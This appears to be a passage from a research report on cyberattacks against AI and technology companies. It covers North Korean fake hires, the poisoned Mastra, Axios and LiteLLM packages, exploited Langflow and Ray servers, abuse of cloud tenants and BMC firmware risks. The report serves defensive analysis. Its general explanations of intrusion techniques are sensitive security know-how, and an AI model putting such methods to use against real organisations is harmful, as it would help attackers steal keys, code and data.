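In its June report on attacks against technology companies, CrowdStrike (2026) describes how a North Korean group called Famous Chollima used AI-enhanced personas and American front companies to get remote jobs. According to the report, the group was responsible for 47 per cent of state-sponsored "interactive" intrusions in the sector between April 2025 and March 2026. In an interactive intrusion, a person operates the victim's systems directly instead of relying on malware.

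The 47 per cent is Famous Chollima's share of state-linked interactive operations against the technology sector. Criminals carried out 65 per cent of all interactive operations against the sector, so the group's share of the total was at most about 16 per cent. CrowdStrike also estimates that China-linked groups made up more than 58 per cent of state-sponsored "targeted intrusions", but the two figures must have different denominators because they add up to more than 100 per cent. The 47 per cent covers technology companies of every kind, with no separate number for AI.

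Some security companies use the name Famous Chollima for fake interviewers as well as fake employees. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover North Korean 'ClickFake' Campaign Targeting Web3 Pros*, for instance, describes the group as running false job interviews that infect candidates' devices. Recorded Future tracks the two activities separately but has found overlaps, including a probable fake recruiter who behaved like one of the IT workers, so some people may do both jobs.

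### Why a small company is exposed

Suppose the roof-counting company wins its defence contract and needs two more engineers within a month. It advertises the jobs as remote to attract more applicants, and the founder interviews them by video between other meetings. The men in the Georgia case had to earn their employers' trust before they could reach anything worth stealing. A fake employee at this ten-person company might not have to, because new engineers get access to the cloud account, source code and training data in their first week.

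When small companies hire quickly, they often rely on personal recommendations, which can make matters worse, as the Serbian company discovered. Outsourcing brings a different risk. Recorded Future warns that many of PurpleBravo's targets work for firms that supply IT services or temporary developers, so an infection at one of these firms can spread to its customers. A start-up that outsources a few months of programming may also never interview the people who do it.

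Larger employers are not safe either. The Massachusetts scheme's victims included many Fortune 500 companies, which presumably had personnel departments and background checks.

### Money or technology

AI companies pay well and often hire remotely, which is enough to attract fake employees who only want a salary. CrowdStrike thinks Famous Chollima is motivated mainly by money, and Google describes UNC1069 as financially motivated.

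There is some evidence of wider aims. Recorded Future found that PurpleDelta had got into at least ten organisations, where its workers recorded internal meetings. The company also concluded that the workers had taken source code and other proprietary data in support of North Korean state objectives. SecurityWeek's account of Google's research on the defence industry describes North Korean groups that both spy and place workers at defence firms. But no fake recruiter or fake employee is publicly known to have taken an AI company's model weights or training code. The case of the Californian contractor comes closest, but it isn't clear that the stolen files had anything to do with AI.

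## How does a poisoned software package reach an AI company?

Hackers who deceive an engineer usually get into one company, but they can get into thousands if that engineer can publish software that other companies install. North Korean hackers did this at least twice in 2026. In March they took over the account of the lead developer of Axios, a package that programs use to fetch data over the web. In June they took over an account that could publish Mastra, a toolkit for building AI agents. Installing software, which companies do many times a day, was enough to compromise the affected companies.

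### What happens when someone installs a package

A package is a bundle of code that does a common job, such as counting the days between two dates. Anyone can open an account on npm, the main registry for JavaScript, or PyPI, the one for Python, and add a package. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), people create about 700 to 800 new projects there every day.

Most packages rely on other packages, called dependencies, which have dependencies of their own. Suppose the roof-counting company wants an assistant that insurers can ask about storm damage in a particular town. An engineer decides to build it with Mastra and types a short command to install Mastra. The installation tool downloads Mastra, then its dependencies, then their dependencies, and so on. The engineer may end up with hundreds of packages from installing one, mostly written by people they have never heard of.

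Each release of a package has a version number, usually in three parts, such as 1.11.21. By convention, a change in the last part means a small fix, and a change in the first part means that programs written for earlier versions may stop working. Developers therefore often specify a range of versions. In npm, a caret (^) before 1.11.21 means that version or any later one below 2.0.0, and npm normally picks the newest. Both bug fixes and malware can reach users this way without anyone choosing the new version.

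A project can also keep a lock file, which records the exact version of every package from an earlier installation. A tool that follows the lock file strictly will reinstall those versions and ignore newer ones. But a new project doesn't have a lock file, some teams never make one, and others refresh theirs regularly to get the latest fixes.

Some packages need to be set up for the particular computer they are on, so at the time of these attacks npm let a package include an installation script that ran automatically after the download. (In *easy-day-js Supply Chain Attack Hits Mastra AI in npm*, OX Security expected npm to start phasing these scripts out in July 2026.) The script has the same permissions as the person who started the installation, so on an engineer's laptop it can read the engineer's files, including any cloud keys. Even if the engineer deleted Mastra a minute after installing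 it, without ever using it, a malicious script would already have finished running and put a copy of the malware somewhere else.

Build pipelines install packages too, often from scratch each time they test or release a product, and usually with nobody watching.

Most malware on PyPI arrives in new packages, many with names that resemble popular ones so that people will install them by mistake. Hackers can reach far more people by adding malware to a widely used package. To do this, they exploit a weakness in the project's release process or steal the keys of someone allowed to publish. The malware can then search the computers it infects for more publishing keys, which the hackers can use to poison other packages. In the Mastra attack, the hackers put their malware in a lookalike package and used trusted packages to deliver it.

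### The Mastra attack

Mastra is free, and its central package has about 4 million downloads a month, according to an analysis for the security company Snyk, *A Forgotten Contributor Account Compromised the Entire Mastra npm Package Scope* (Corneci, 2026).

The hackers took over an npm account that could publish every Mastra package. In a podcast episode after the attack, Mastra (2026) traced the break-in to a fake Microsoft Teams call. Penligent's *Mastra npm Supply Chain Attack, What easy-day-js Did and How to Respond*, a security vendor's article that draws on Mastra's incident report, adds that the npm account's owner first received a message from a hijacked LinkedIn account, then clicked a suspicious link during the call. Mastra required multifactor authentication for its maintainers, but the hackers had stolen a publishing token, a kind of password for automated tools, and Mastra's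 settings let anyone with such a token skip the second step.

Early analyses blamed a forgotten account. Corneci says it belonged to a former contributor who published some test versions in late 2024 and early 2025, then stopped, and that nobody revoked the contributor's access. According to Penligent, though, Mastra identified the owner as a current employee. The company presumably knows who works for it, and because it normally publishes through an automated pipeline, an employee who had stopped publishing by hand could easily look like a former contributor to outsiders. Either way, the account kept the right to publish more than a hundred packages for over a year, apparently without using it.

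The hackers first used a separate account to publish a package called easy-day-js, a copy of dayjs, a date package with more than 57 million downloads a week. The first version contained only ordinary date code, which gave the package a clean history. About eighteen hours later, the hackers published an update that added a malicious installation script but left the main file of date code unchanged.

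They then released new versions of the Mastra packages. The only change to the main package was an added dependency on easy-day-js, which Mastra's own code never used. The dependency allowed the harmless version 1.11.21 or any later version below 2.0.0, so installation tools downloaded the malicious 1.11.22, which was already available. The hackers uploaded their versions straight to npm and left Mastra's public source code unchanged, so an engineer who read the source before installing the toolkit would have found nothing wrong.

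The first three times below come from Microsoft. The last two come from Mastra's incident report, as summarised by Penligent, converted from Pacific time.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 June, 07:05 | The hackers publish the harmless lookalike |
| 17 June, 01:01 | They publish the malicious update |
| 17 June, 01:20 | They publish the poisoned main package and more than 140 others |
| 17 June, about 03:45 | Mastra learns of the attack |
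| 17 June, 06:57 | Mastra has withdrawn the malicious versions it identified or marked them as deprecated |

Microsoft discovered the attack because someone had published the new release of the main Mastra package by hand, while every earlier version had come from Mastra's automated pipeline. The publisher's account was registered to an address at Tutamail, an anonymous email service that the account behind easy-day-js also used. Microsoft also found no change in Mastra's source code that explained why the AI agent toolkit needed another date package.

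Another security company, Socket, may have issued an alert before any Mastra package was poisoned. *Mastra npm Supply Chain Attack 2026* (Choda, 2026) reports that Socket said it flagged easy-day-js within six minutes of publication. If this refers to the malicious version, the alert came by 01:07. Other researchers saw the first poisoned Mastra package at about 01:12. But such an alert does not by itself remove a package from npm. Mastra did not find out for another two and a half hours, and it temporarily lost access to some of its own packages during the cleanup.

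### Why the counts differ

Accounts of the attack differ on how many packages were poisoned and how quickly they were released. Microsoft counts more than 140 packages, and The Hacker News' *145 Mastra npm Packages Compromised via Hijacked Contributor Account* (2026) reports as many as 145. SecurityWeek's *North Korean Hackers Blamed for Mastra NPM Supply Chain Attack* reports 141 in 45 minutes, while the cloud security company Wiz reports 116 in 27 minutes. Choda also cites the security company StepSecurity's figure of more than 140 in 88 minutes.

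The number 116 matches Mastra's count of what the attacker published with the stolen token between 01:12 and 01:37. Socket saw malicious releases continue until about 02:36, so Mastra's count may omit later ones. Penligent says totals also differ because researchers checked the registry at different times and some included easy-day-js itself. "More than a hundred" is a safe estimate, and a company that uses Mastra only needs to know whether it installed one of the versions on the published lists.

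### Exposed machines and compromised machines

Microsoft says any computer or pipeline that installed or updated the affected packages after the hackers released their versions is "potentially exposed". The hackers gained control only if the installation tool selected a poisoned version, installation scripts were switched on, and the package's script reached the hackers' server.

If it did, it downloaded a second program, secretly started it and deleted itself. The second program set itself to start at every login on Windows, Mac or Linux, under names that resembled ordinary developer tools. It sent the hackers details of the computer, including its installed applications, browser history and any cryptocurrency wallet extensions, and then kept checking their server for instructions. The hackers could use these details to decide which computers were worth more effort.

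The hackers installed a second backdoor, this one for Windows, on what Microsoft calls high-value targets. It began by deleting the record of recent commands. The hackers also set Microsoft's antivirus software to ignore a system folder and added a program that ran with the highest privileges and started with the computer, even if nobody logged in. Microsoft saw this happen, so it is firm evidence that the hackers fully controlled at least some machines. The company did not publish how many machines were affected or who owned them, so it isn't clear whether any belonged to an AI company.

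It is also unclear what the hackers took. Corneci calls the second program a wallet stealer, but Penligent cites analyses by the security companies Socket and JFrog which found that it listed wallet extensions without copying their contents. The hackers could have sent it further code to copy those contents, or anything else the user could open. Choda reviewed the public accounts up to the end of September and found no figure for what the hackers stole.

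*Mastra npm Supply Chain Attack* (Likhith, StepSecurity, 2026) gives a combined 1.1 million downloads a week for the packages affected by the attack, while SecurityWeek gives about 8 million. Both numbers describe downloads in a normal week, not copies of the malware. One team can account for many downloads, because a single installation can involve several Mastra packages and a busy pipeline may download the same package dozens of times a day. Teams whose tools strictly followed a lock file from before the attack would have received the old, clean version.

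The roof-counting company might struggle to tell which group it was in. If its pipeline installed a poisoned version overnight and the engineer then updated to a safe one, the project could look clean in the morning. Someone would have to check the pipeline's old logs, if it kept any. Machines used to build AI agents also tend to hold the keys to paid AI models and cloud accounts, so the company would probably need to replace all of those keys even if it found no proof of theft.

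### How hackers deceived the maintainer of Axios

The Axios attack came eleven weeks earlier and followed a similar plan, but it targeted a much more widely used package. Axios is downloaded over 100 million times a week, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack*. The Hacker News (2026) attributes the attack to UNC1069, the group behind the fake Zoom meeting at a financial technology company.

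Jason Saayman, the lead maintainer, published an unusually detailed account of how it happened. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026), a post to an open-source security mailing list, reproduces much of it. About two weeks before the attack, someone posing as the founder of a real company wrote to Saayman. The hackers had copied the founder's likeness and the company's branding. They invited Saayman to a real Slack workspace, which had channels sharing the company's LinkedIn posts. It also had profiles, which he later presumed were fake, of the company's staff and several other open-source maintainers.

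The hackers then arranged a Teams meeting, which several people appeared to attend. Saayman saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. He assumed it had to do with Teams and installed the missing item, which was a remote access trojan that gave the hackers his npm login.

People are easily deceived this way when they are in a hurry. The programmer Willison (2026) wrote in *The Axios supply chain attack used individually targeted social engineering* that he often has to install meeting software at the last moment and clicks yes to everything to avoid being late. Two weeks spent deceiving one person is little effort for access to a package with 100 million weekly downloads.

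The hackers again put the malicious code in a new dependency, which they had first published the day before. They released one poisoned version of Axios at 00:21 UTC on 31 March and another, for users of an older series, at around 01:00. By then people were posting warnings on the project's page, and the hackers used Saayman's account to delete them. At 01:38 another developer on the project pointed out the deletions and contacted npm, which removed both versions at 03:15, just under three hours after the first was released.

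### A poisoned package at OpenAI

During those three hours, an automated job at OpenAI downloaded and ran the first poisoned version. The job was part of the process that signs the company's Mac apps, including ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex. A signature lets a Mac check that an app comes from its stated developer. The job had access to OpenAI's signing certificate and to the material it uses for notarisation, a further check by Apple. An attacker who stole both could have passed off malware as an OpenAI app.

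OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (10 April 2026) concluded that the malware had "likely" not stolen the certificate. Its reasons included the order of the steps in the job and when the malware ran relative to the certificate's arrival. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data, compromised its systems or intellectual property, or altered its software. It also said the incident had not affected customers' passwords or API keys.

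OpenAI nevertheless treated the certificate as stolen. It replaced the certificate, hired an outside forensics firm, checked that nobody had used the old one to get software notarised, and told Mac users to update their apps by 8 May. It waited four weeks to revoke the old certificate fully because full revocation could stop Macs from opening newly downloaded copies of older, genuine apps.

OpenAI is the only public source for most of this, and it has an obvious interest in reporting that nothing was stolen. But its statement specifies what went wrong. The job identified one of its components by a label that can later point to different code, instead of by the fingerprint of one exact version. It also set no minimum age for new packages, and even a one-day minimum would have kept the poisoned Axios out.

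The malware ran on an OpenAI system, so this was an intrusion even if nothing was stolen. It went further than the SweetSpecter emails of 2024, which are not known to have infected anyone. No public evidence suggests that the hackers behind the Axios attack were targeting OpenAI in particular. They poisoned a package that much of the software industry uses, and OpenAI was one of many organisations that installed it.

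OpenAI had a more damaging incident six weeks later. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that another poisoned npm package infected two employees' devices. This time the company confirmed that "limited credential material" was stolen from some of its internal source code repositories. Those repositories held signing certificates for several kinds of device, so OpenAI had to replace certificates again. The statement describes the attack as part of a wider campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud and does not link it to a state.

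After the Axios attack, OpenAI had begun rolling out a minimum age for new packages across the company, but the two devices did not have the new settings yet. Somebody at the roof-counting company could make the same change to its ten or so laptops and one pipeline in an afternoon, but security may not be part of anyone's job there.

### LiteLLM and Mercor

Criminals use poisoned packages too, and one of their attacks in March 2026 was more closely connected to AI than the Axios attack. It targeted LiteLLM, a Python package that lets a program send requests to many companies' AI models in the same way. People install it 15 to 20 million times a week, often without knowing, because other AI tools depend on it. SecurityWeek cites an estimate that it is in 36 per cent of cloud environments.

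The attackers, a group called TeamPCP, reached LiteLLM by first compromising Trivy, a program that LiteLLM's build pipeline used to scan software for known weaknesses. According to PyPI, the compromised scanner exposed a token for publishing packages. On 24 March, the attackers bypassed LiteLLM's normal release process and uploaded two malicious versions directly to PyPI. Datadog Security Labs traces the wider campaign from Trivy through npm and the security companies Aqua Security and Checkmarx to PyPI.

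The malware collected passwords and keys, including those for cloud accounts and databases, and sent them to a server whose address resembled LiteLLM's. One of the two versions also contained a file that Python reads every time it starts, so the malware could run even if no program on the machine used LiteLLM. In the Mastra attack, npm's installation scripts similarly allowed malware to run without any program using the package.

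Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* reports that a programming mistake exposed the attack by making the malware start new copies of itself until the computer crashed, and suggests that better-written code might have gone unnoticed.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI says they were available for two hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is much more plausible because it counted over 119,000 downloads of those versions. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, so 40 minutes would produce only about 68,000 downloads, even if every user had received a malicious version. PyPI also used these numbers to estimate that 40 to 50 per cent of installations simply fetched the latest version, a rare measurement of how many users would receive a poisoned update almost immediately. It does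 not measure how many separate companies were affected, since automated systems account for many installations.

LiteLLM told users that its cloud service and its official ready-made server image were safe. The image used fixed versions of its dependencies and did not rely on the poisoned packages.

About a week later, Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. Mercor recruits experts to help train AI models for customers including OpenAI. It was reportedly valued at $10 billion in October 2025, so it is a start-up only in a loose sense. It might hold information about how several leading developers train their models. A different group, the extortion gang Lapsus$, had meanwhile listed Mercor on its website and claimed to have its data. Smalley, in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, reports that Lapsus$ claimed to have hundreds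 of gigabytes, while SecurityWeek reports a claim of over four terabytes, which Lapsus$ was auctioning. The claimed data included 939 gigabytes of source code, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks attacks for security professionals.

The SANS update describes the breach as a direct consequence of the LiteLLM attack. In its statement, Mercor confirmed only an incident connected with LiteLLM. The company did not say what was taken, and it did not immediately answer Smalley's questions about the claims by Lapsus$. Infinity Compliance, a website that relays TechCrunch's reporting, mentions published samples that included Slack messages and videos of Mercor's AI talking to contractors. If the samples are genuine, Lapsus$ had at least some of Mercor's data, but they don't show how it got the data.

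The LiteLLM malware was built to collect passwords and keys, not terabytes of files. If the malware led to the theft of those files, somebody would have had to use the stolen keys to log in to Mercor's systems and copy them. TeamPCP could have done this and passed the data to Lapsus$, or it could have handed over only the keys. The public evidence also does not rule out that Lapsus$ broke in separately at around the same time.

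## Which software flaws and cloud connections have attackers used?

Some attackers exploit flaws in devices or programs that face the internet. Others look for tools left open without a login, or break into a supplier and use its cloud account to enter its customers' accounts. Hackers tied to the Chinese state have used flaws and supplier accounts against technology companies. Attacks on AI software itself look mostly criminal, although China-linked hackers have exploited it at least once and Iranian hackers may have too.

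### BRICKSTORM and the devices nobody watches

Firewalls, remote-access gateways and web applications have to accept connections from strangers. A flaw in one of these systems may let a stranger skip the login or run commands on the machine. The maker normally publishes a fix and an advisory describing the flaw. A flaw that attackers exploit before the maker has a fix is called a zero-day.

*Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, had investigated since March 2025. The victims included American law firms, technology companies, outsourcing firms and providers of online software. Google attributes the intrusions to UNC5221 and closely related groups, which it suspects are linked to China. Other companies have treated UNC5221 as another name for the Chinese group Silk Typhoon, but Google does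 not currently consider them the same.

The hackers installed a backdoor called BRICKSTORM, mostly on network devices and other appliances that can't run ordinary security software. They went undetected for 393 days on average. Many victims no longer had logs from the time of the break-in, so Mandiant often could not work out how the hackers had got in. Mandiant confirmed that they had used a zero-day in at least one case. In others, it saw the hackers operating from devices at the edge of the network early on, but could not prove that they had exploited a flaw to get there.

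The hackers often moved from these devices to VMware vCenter, which manages a company's virtual machines (simulated computers that share physical ones). In at least two cases they copied virtual machines that controlled logins or stored passwords. They never switched the copies on, so the security software inside didn't run, but they could still read the files. In several cases they used genuine logins to download source code, and in some they read the email of developers and system administrators. After one victim began investigating, the hackers installed a new copy of BRICKSTORM, set to stay silent for months.

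Governments have been firmer about who was responsible. *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the NSA and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, attributes the malware to Chinese state-sponsored hackers and reports that most victims were in government services and information technology. At one organisation, the hackers were on a web server on 11 April 2024 and inside the internal network a day later. They reached vCenter with a login belonging to a managed service provider, an outside firm that manages other organisations' computers, and kept their access until at least 3 September 2025. The agencies don't know how the hackers got onto the web server.

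Neither report names an AI company as a victim. The roof-counting company rents its computers and probably doesn't run vCenter, but its software suppliers might. Yoder and colleagues think that data from such suppliers could help the hackers find new zero-days, and that the hackers could use the suppliers' networks to reach customers.

### Flaws in AI software

Langflow is a free tool, now owned by IBM, for building AI agents by connecting blocks on a screen. An engineer could use it to make the storm-damage assistant from the Mastra example without writing much code. Users often put Langflow on the internet so others can try what they have built.

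*Same Target, Different Playbooks*, by Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity of VulnCheck, counts twelve Langflow flaws that attackers had exploited by August 2026. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, had known of only one before that year. CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws included six of the twelve. In September, VulnCheck saw the first attacks on another flaw, which had been public since January, according to Security Affairs' *Hackers Target Langflow in CVE-2026-0768 Attacks*.

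The flaw that researchers published in March 2026 was in the Langflow feature that lets visitors run a public workflow without logging in. The feature also accepted workflows supplied by visitors and ran any program code in them on the server. Another flaw affected default installations of every Langflow version from 1.0.0 to 1.10.0. In an August alert, *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS*, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore warned that an attacker could use this second flaw to take over the server without logging in.

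Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) records the first attempt to exploit that flaw in March, within 20 hours of the advisory and before anyone had published code for doing so. The attackers seem to have worked out what to do from the details in the advisory. About five hours later, one of them was copying the server's settings, which often contain keys. Sysdig, which sells tools for detecting such attacks, says organisations take a median of about 20 days to install a fix.

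Software maintainers are sometimes slow to release fixes. The Stack reports that the security company Tenable told Langflow's maintainers about a different flaw in January 2026, and that the maintainers took six months to acknowledge and fix it. Attackers were exploiting the flaw by May.

The servers in Sysdig's account were decoys set up by its researchers. Sysdig saw attacks from six internet addresses in the first 48 hours, but four sent identical requests and probably belonged to one operator. VulnCheck's count of more than 15,000 successful attacks also comes from decoys, and it found only hundreds of real Langflow servers that were still vulnerable. These figures are good evidence that attackers constantly look for Langflow, but they don't show how many companies lost anything.

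VulnCheck thinks two intruders who broke into its decoys were after money. One installed a remote access trojan and ran a program that collected credentials, which took about 20 seconds. The other got in through a flaw that CISA had listed as exploited almost a year earlier, started mining cryptocurrency, switched off the machine's audit log and then scanned for more victims.

One Langflow flaw may be linked to Iran through MuddyWater, a group affiliated with the country's intelligence ministry. The Hacker News' *Iran-Linked MuddyWater Hackers Target U.S. Networks With New Dindoor Backdoor* (2026) describes the group inside the networks of American banks and airports, among others. Researchers found a server that the group had left exposed and published its contents in Ctrl-Alt-Intel's *MuddyWater Exposed* (2026). SOC Prime's summary, also called *MuddyWater Exposed* (2026), describes the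 group opportunistically trying many flaws in internet-facing software. A fix for the Langflow flaw was available by December 2025, but on 29 May the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Langflow* (2026) was still warning of active attacks. Even if MuddyWater did use the flaw, it tried so many others that this wouldn't necessarily show an interest in AI.

A clearer case comes from November 2026. Kovacs (2026), in *Amazon*, reports Amazon's finding that China-linked hackers used autonomous AI agents, called Cairn, to discover and exploit a zero-day in MONAI Label, which medical researchers use to label scans for training AI models. "China-linked" is a looser description than "state-sponsored", and hospitals as well as AI developers run this software, so this may not have been an attempt to steal AI. But it means that developers of little-known AI tools can no longer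 count on human hackers' lack of interest to protect their software, because AI agents can examine code that few people would have spent a week on.

Researchers have also found serious flaws in software from Nvidia, whose chips run most AI models. In July 2025 Wiz described one in the Nvidia Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to the AI chips. Containers are sealed-off spaces for running programs, and cloud providers use them to keep customers apart on a shared machine. The flaw could let a malicious container break out and control the whole machine, including other customers' models and data. A month later Wiz described a set of flaws in Nvidia's Triton Inference Server, which runs models and answers requests. An error message revealed the name of a private area of memory, which an outsider could use to take over the server without logging in. Nvidia fixed both problems. Wiz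 presented them as its own discoveries, not as attacks it had caught, which distinguishes them from the Langflow flaws.

### ShadowRay and AI tools with no login

A tool can be open to attackers even when it works as its makers intended. Ray is a free framework that divides large AI jobs, such as training a model, among many machines. Anyone who can reach its control page can submit a job without logging in. A job is a program, so a stranger who can reach the page can run any code on the whole cluster.

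Ray's maintainers say it is meant only for a strictly controlled network, where everyone who can reach the page is trusted. They therefore dispute that this is a flaw and have never directly fixed it, so there is no safe version to upgrade to. Oligo Security, which named the attacks ShadowRay in March 2024, found that because of the dispute, most tools that scan software for known flaws didn't flag the problem. Attackers had already taken over thousands of exposed Ray servers, some for at least seven months.

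A firewall would have prevented these attacks, and Ray's documentation tells users to isolate the software. But a researcher who wants to check on a training run from home may open Ray's dashboard to the internet for an evening and forget to close it. Ray would keep working normally, so the researcher might not notice the mistake.

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign, which may have begun in September 2024 and which Oligo discovered in November 2025. By then more than 230,000 Ray servers were reachable from the internet, up from a few thousand. Many belonged to start-ups and research labs. The count includes some decoys, and Oligo confirmed only that an unspecified portion of the servers were vulnerable or compromised.

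The attackers were mostly mining cryptocurrency. They used Ray's scheduler to start their program on every machine in a cluster, as a legitimate user would. They limited themselves to about 60 per cent of the processors and hid their use of the AI chips, so Ray's control page showed the chips as idle. They also searched for Amazon cloud credentials. Several groups competed for the same machines, and their programs shut down one another's miners and sometimes the owner's work.

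The whole operation looks like the work of criminals rather than a government. The attackers prepared a separate version of their malware for machines in China, but it mainly downloaded files from sites that work there, which isn't evidence of government involvement. A state-linked group could use the same open page with no extra skill, and might have good reason to leave the miners alone, since the break-in would be blamed on them. There is no confirmed public case of a state-linked group doing this.

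### Getting in through a supplier's cloud account

Companies routinely give other companies access to their cloud accounts. The roof-counting company might connect a scheduling program to everyone's email and calendars, or pay a reseller to manage its Microsoft subscription. Both need standing permission to enter the account, so a hacker who breaks into either one gets that permission too.

Murky Panda, a Chinese group, specialises in reaching victims through their cloud providers. CrowdStrike has investigated the group's intrusions since 2023 and says the activity matches what others call Silk Typhoon. The group mainly targets government, technology, academic, legal and professional services organisations in North America. In at least two cases, it used zero-days (previously unknown software flaws) to enter the cloud systems of online software providers, then studied how the software worked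 to find a way to their customers.

The hackers reached customers of one of these providers by using a secret that belonged to the provider's software. Microsoft's login system for businesses, Entra ID, gives each customer a separate area called a tenant. When a customer installs an outside program, Entra ID creates a kind of account for it in the customer's tenant, with the permissions the customer has agreed to. The provider's program proves its identity with the same secret in every customer's tenant. CrowdStrike concluded that Murky Panda had almost certainly stolen this secret. The hackers then logged in to customers' tenants as the program and read their email.

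Multifactor authentication for employees doesn't help here, because no employee is logging in. In the customer's records, the attack looks like a normal connection from a program the customer installed, though perhaps from an unusual IP address.

In another case, the group broke into a Microsoft reseller and took over an account with full administrative rights in all its customers' tenants. It used the account to create a temporary user in one customer's tenant and let that user add secrets to existing programs. The hackers could then log in as those programs, some of which could read email. One of the programs could also add secrets itself, which gave the hackers a second way to stay in the tenant. The Hacker News (2025) describes what appears to be the same intrusion, dates it to late 2024 and places the customer in North America.

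CrowdStrike calls this route rare and says few defenders watch for it. Murky Panda also uses much cruder methods, such as password spraying, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts. In the year to March 2026 it tried this against more than 340 organisations, most of them American, and technology companies were among the most affected. CrowdStrike thinks AI is "likely" a high-value target for Chinese groups generally, but it has not named an AI company among Murky Panda's victims. TechInformed reports that, when asked about CrowdStrike's findings, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington told Reuters that China opposes hacking and rejected "vilification and smears".

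In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service, whom it calls Midnight Blizzard, had used an old test account to get into its corporate email. They began password spraying in late November 2023 and got into the account, which didn't have multifactor authentication. It was in a separate test tenant with nothing valuable in it, but through it they took control of an old test program that still had powerful permissions in Microsoft's main corporate tenant. They used that program to create other programs and gave them permission to read any mailbox.

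The hackers read the email of some senior leaders and of staff in the security and legal departments. Microsoft said they were at first looking for what it knew about them, so there is no reason to think they were after its AI work. In March 2024 the company added that they had used what they found to reach some of its source code and internal systems. The hackers abused a link between two parts of Microsoft in much the same way as Murky Panda abused the link between a supplier and its customers. UNC5221 later used the same kind of permission to read its victims' email.

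Criminals also use connections between companies, as they did in the second Fireworks AI break-in. In 2025 Dirk-jan Mollema, a Dutch security researcher, found a flaw that broke the separation between tenants altogether. An old part of Microsoft's Entra ID didn't check which tenant certain login tokens came from, so he could have made himself an administrator in almost any company's tenant. Microsoft fixed the flaw and found no sign that anyone had abused it.

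The table sorts the main cases by who has used each route.

| Route | State-linked use | Criminal use | Shown only by researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in internet-facing software | BRICKSTORM, with a zero-day in at least one case (Yoder and colleagues); MONAI Label, by China-linked hackers (Kovacs) | Langflow, seen on decoys (Reiter and colleagues; Sysdig) | Nvidia's container and inference software (Wiz) |
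| AI tool without a login | No firm public case | Ray, for mining and stealing credentials (Lumelsky and Elbaz) | Many exposed Ray servers with no confirmed break-in (Lumelsky and Elbaz) |
| Trusted cloud link | Murky Panda (CrowdStrike); Microsoft's email (Microsoft) | Fireworks AI (Greig) | Entra ID tokens (Mollema) |

The state-linked cases mostly involve ordinary business systems, while the criminal ones mostly involve AI tools. This may reflect what each kind of attacker wants, but it is also partly because some attacks are easier to detect. Cryptocurrency mining is easy to notice, and researchers place decoys where they expect miners to attack. By contrast, UNC5221's victims took more than a year on average to notice the intrusions.

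### What an attacker gains from an AI server

Keys are the easiest thing to steal. Langflow servers, like other machines used to build AI agents, usually hold AI and cloud keys, and Sysdig says they also hold database logins. At the roof-counting company, a server that only answers questions about storm damage might hold a login to the database of every insured building.

An attacker who controls the server can also read customers' prompts as they arrive. If a defence ministry sent drone pictures to the server, the attacker would learn which places the ministry was looking at, and when.

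Model weights are harder to protect on a running server than in storage. A company can encrypt them on disk, but the server normally has to decrypt them into memory to answer requests. Confidential computing is meant to close this gap by using special hardware to shield data while a machine processes it. The specialists whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked it fourth among priorities in AI security. The attackers in the ShadowRay campaigns may well have had access to weights on some clusters, but no theft of weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. Mining cryptocurrency is a simpler way to make quick money than finding a buyer for a stolen model.

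Attackers' last gain is computing power, which AI servers have far more of than most servers. Lumelsky and Elbaz put the rental price of one A100, a powerful Nvidia chip, at $3 to $4 an hour. At that rate, a cluster of eight costs roughly $17,000 to $23,000 a month, so an intruder who takes half of it costs a small company thousands of dollars a month and slows its training runs.

State-linked hackers can use the chips to run their own AI. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google found China-linked hackers doing this on victims' machines, which costs the hackers nothing and makes them harder for outsiders to monitor. If SweetSpecter had run a downloaded model on somebody else's server instead of using ChatGPT, OpenAI would have had no accounts to ban and no AI company would have seen the group's questions.

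## Has compromised hardware been used against AI companies?

Nobody has publicly confirmed a case of hackers using tampered hardware against an AI company. Attackers have planted malware in server management chips at other organizations, and researchers have found serious weaknesses in the kind of servers that run AI. Supermicro, an American server maker, denies a well-known allegation about its circuit boards, and Nvidia denies another about its H20 chips. The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because most tools for detecting intrusions can't inspect the inside of these chips.

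### Where someone could tamper with a server

Before a server reaches an AI company, a chip designer could build a backdoor into one of its chips, a factory worker could add a component to its circuit board, or someone could tamper with it during shipping. Leaked documents published in 2014 describe NSA staff intercepting network equipment on its way to foreign customers, installing surveillance tools and sending it on.

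After a machine is delivered, attackers can change its firmware without physical access. Firmware is the software stored on chips that starts and controls the hardware. Makers send out firmware updates, so attackers can also try to get a malicious one accepted.

The most powerful place to do this is the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer attached to the server's main board. It has its own processor, memory and storage, and it runs whenever the server has power, even if the server is switched off. Administrators use it to remotely restart a machine, view its screen, update its firmware or reinstall its operating system. InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* (2026) points out that clouds built on AI chips can have thousands of servers on shared management networks, so an attacker who controls one BMC may be able to reach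 others.

Suppose the roof-counting company bought a server and found malware on it. An engineer would probably wipe the disk and reinstall everything. But the BMC keeps its firmware on a separate chip, so malicious firmware there would remain even if the engineer replaced the disk. It could then infect the fresh system, because the BMC can supply the software from which the server starts.

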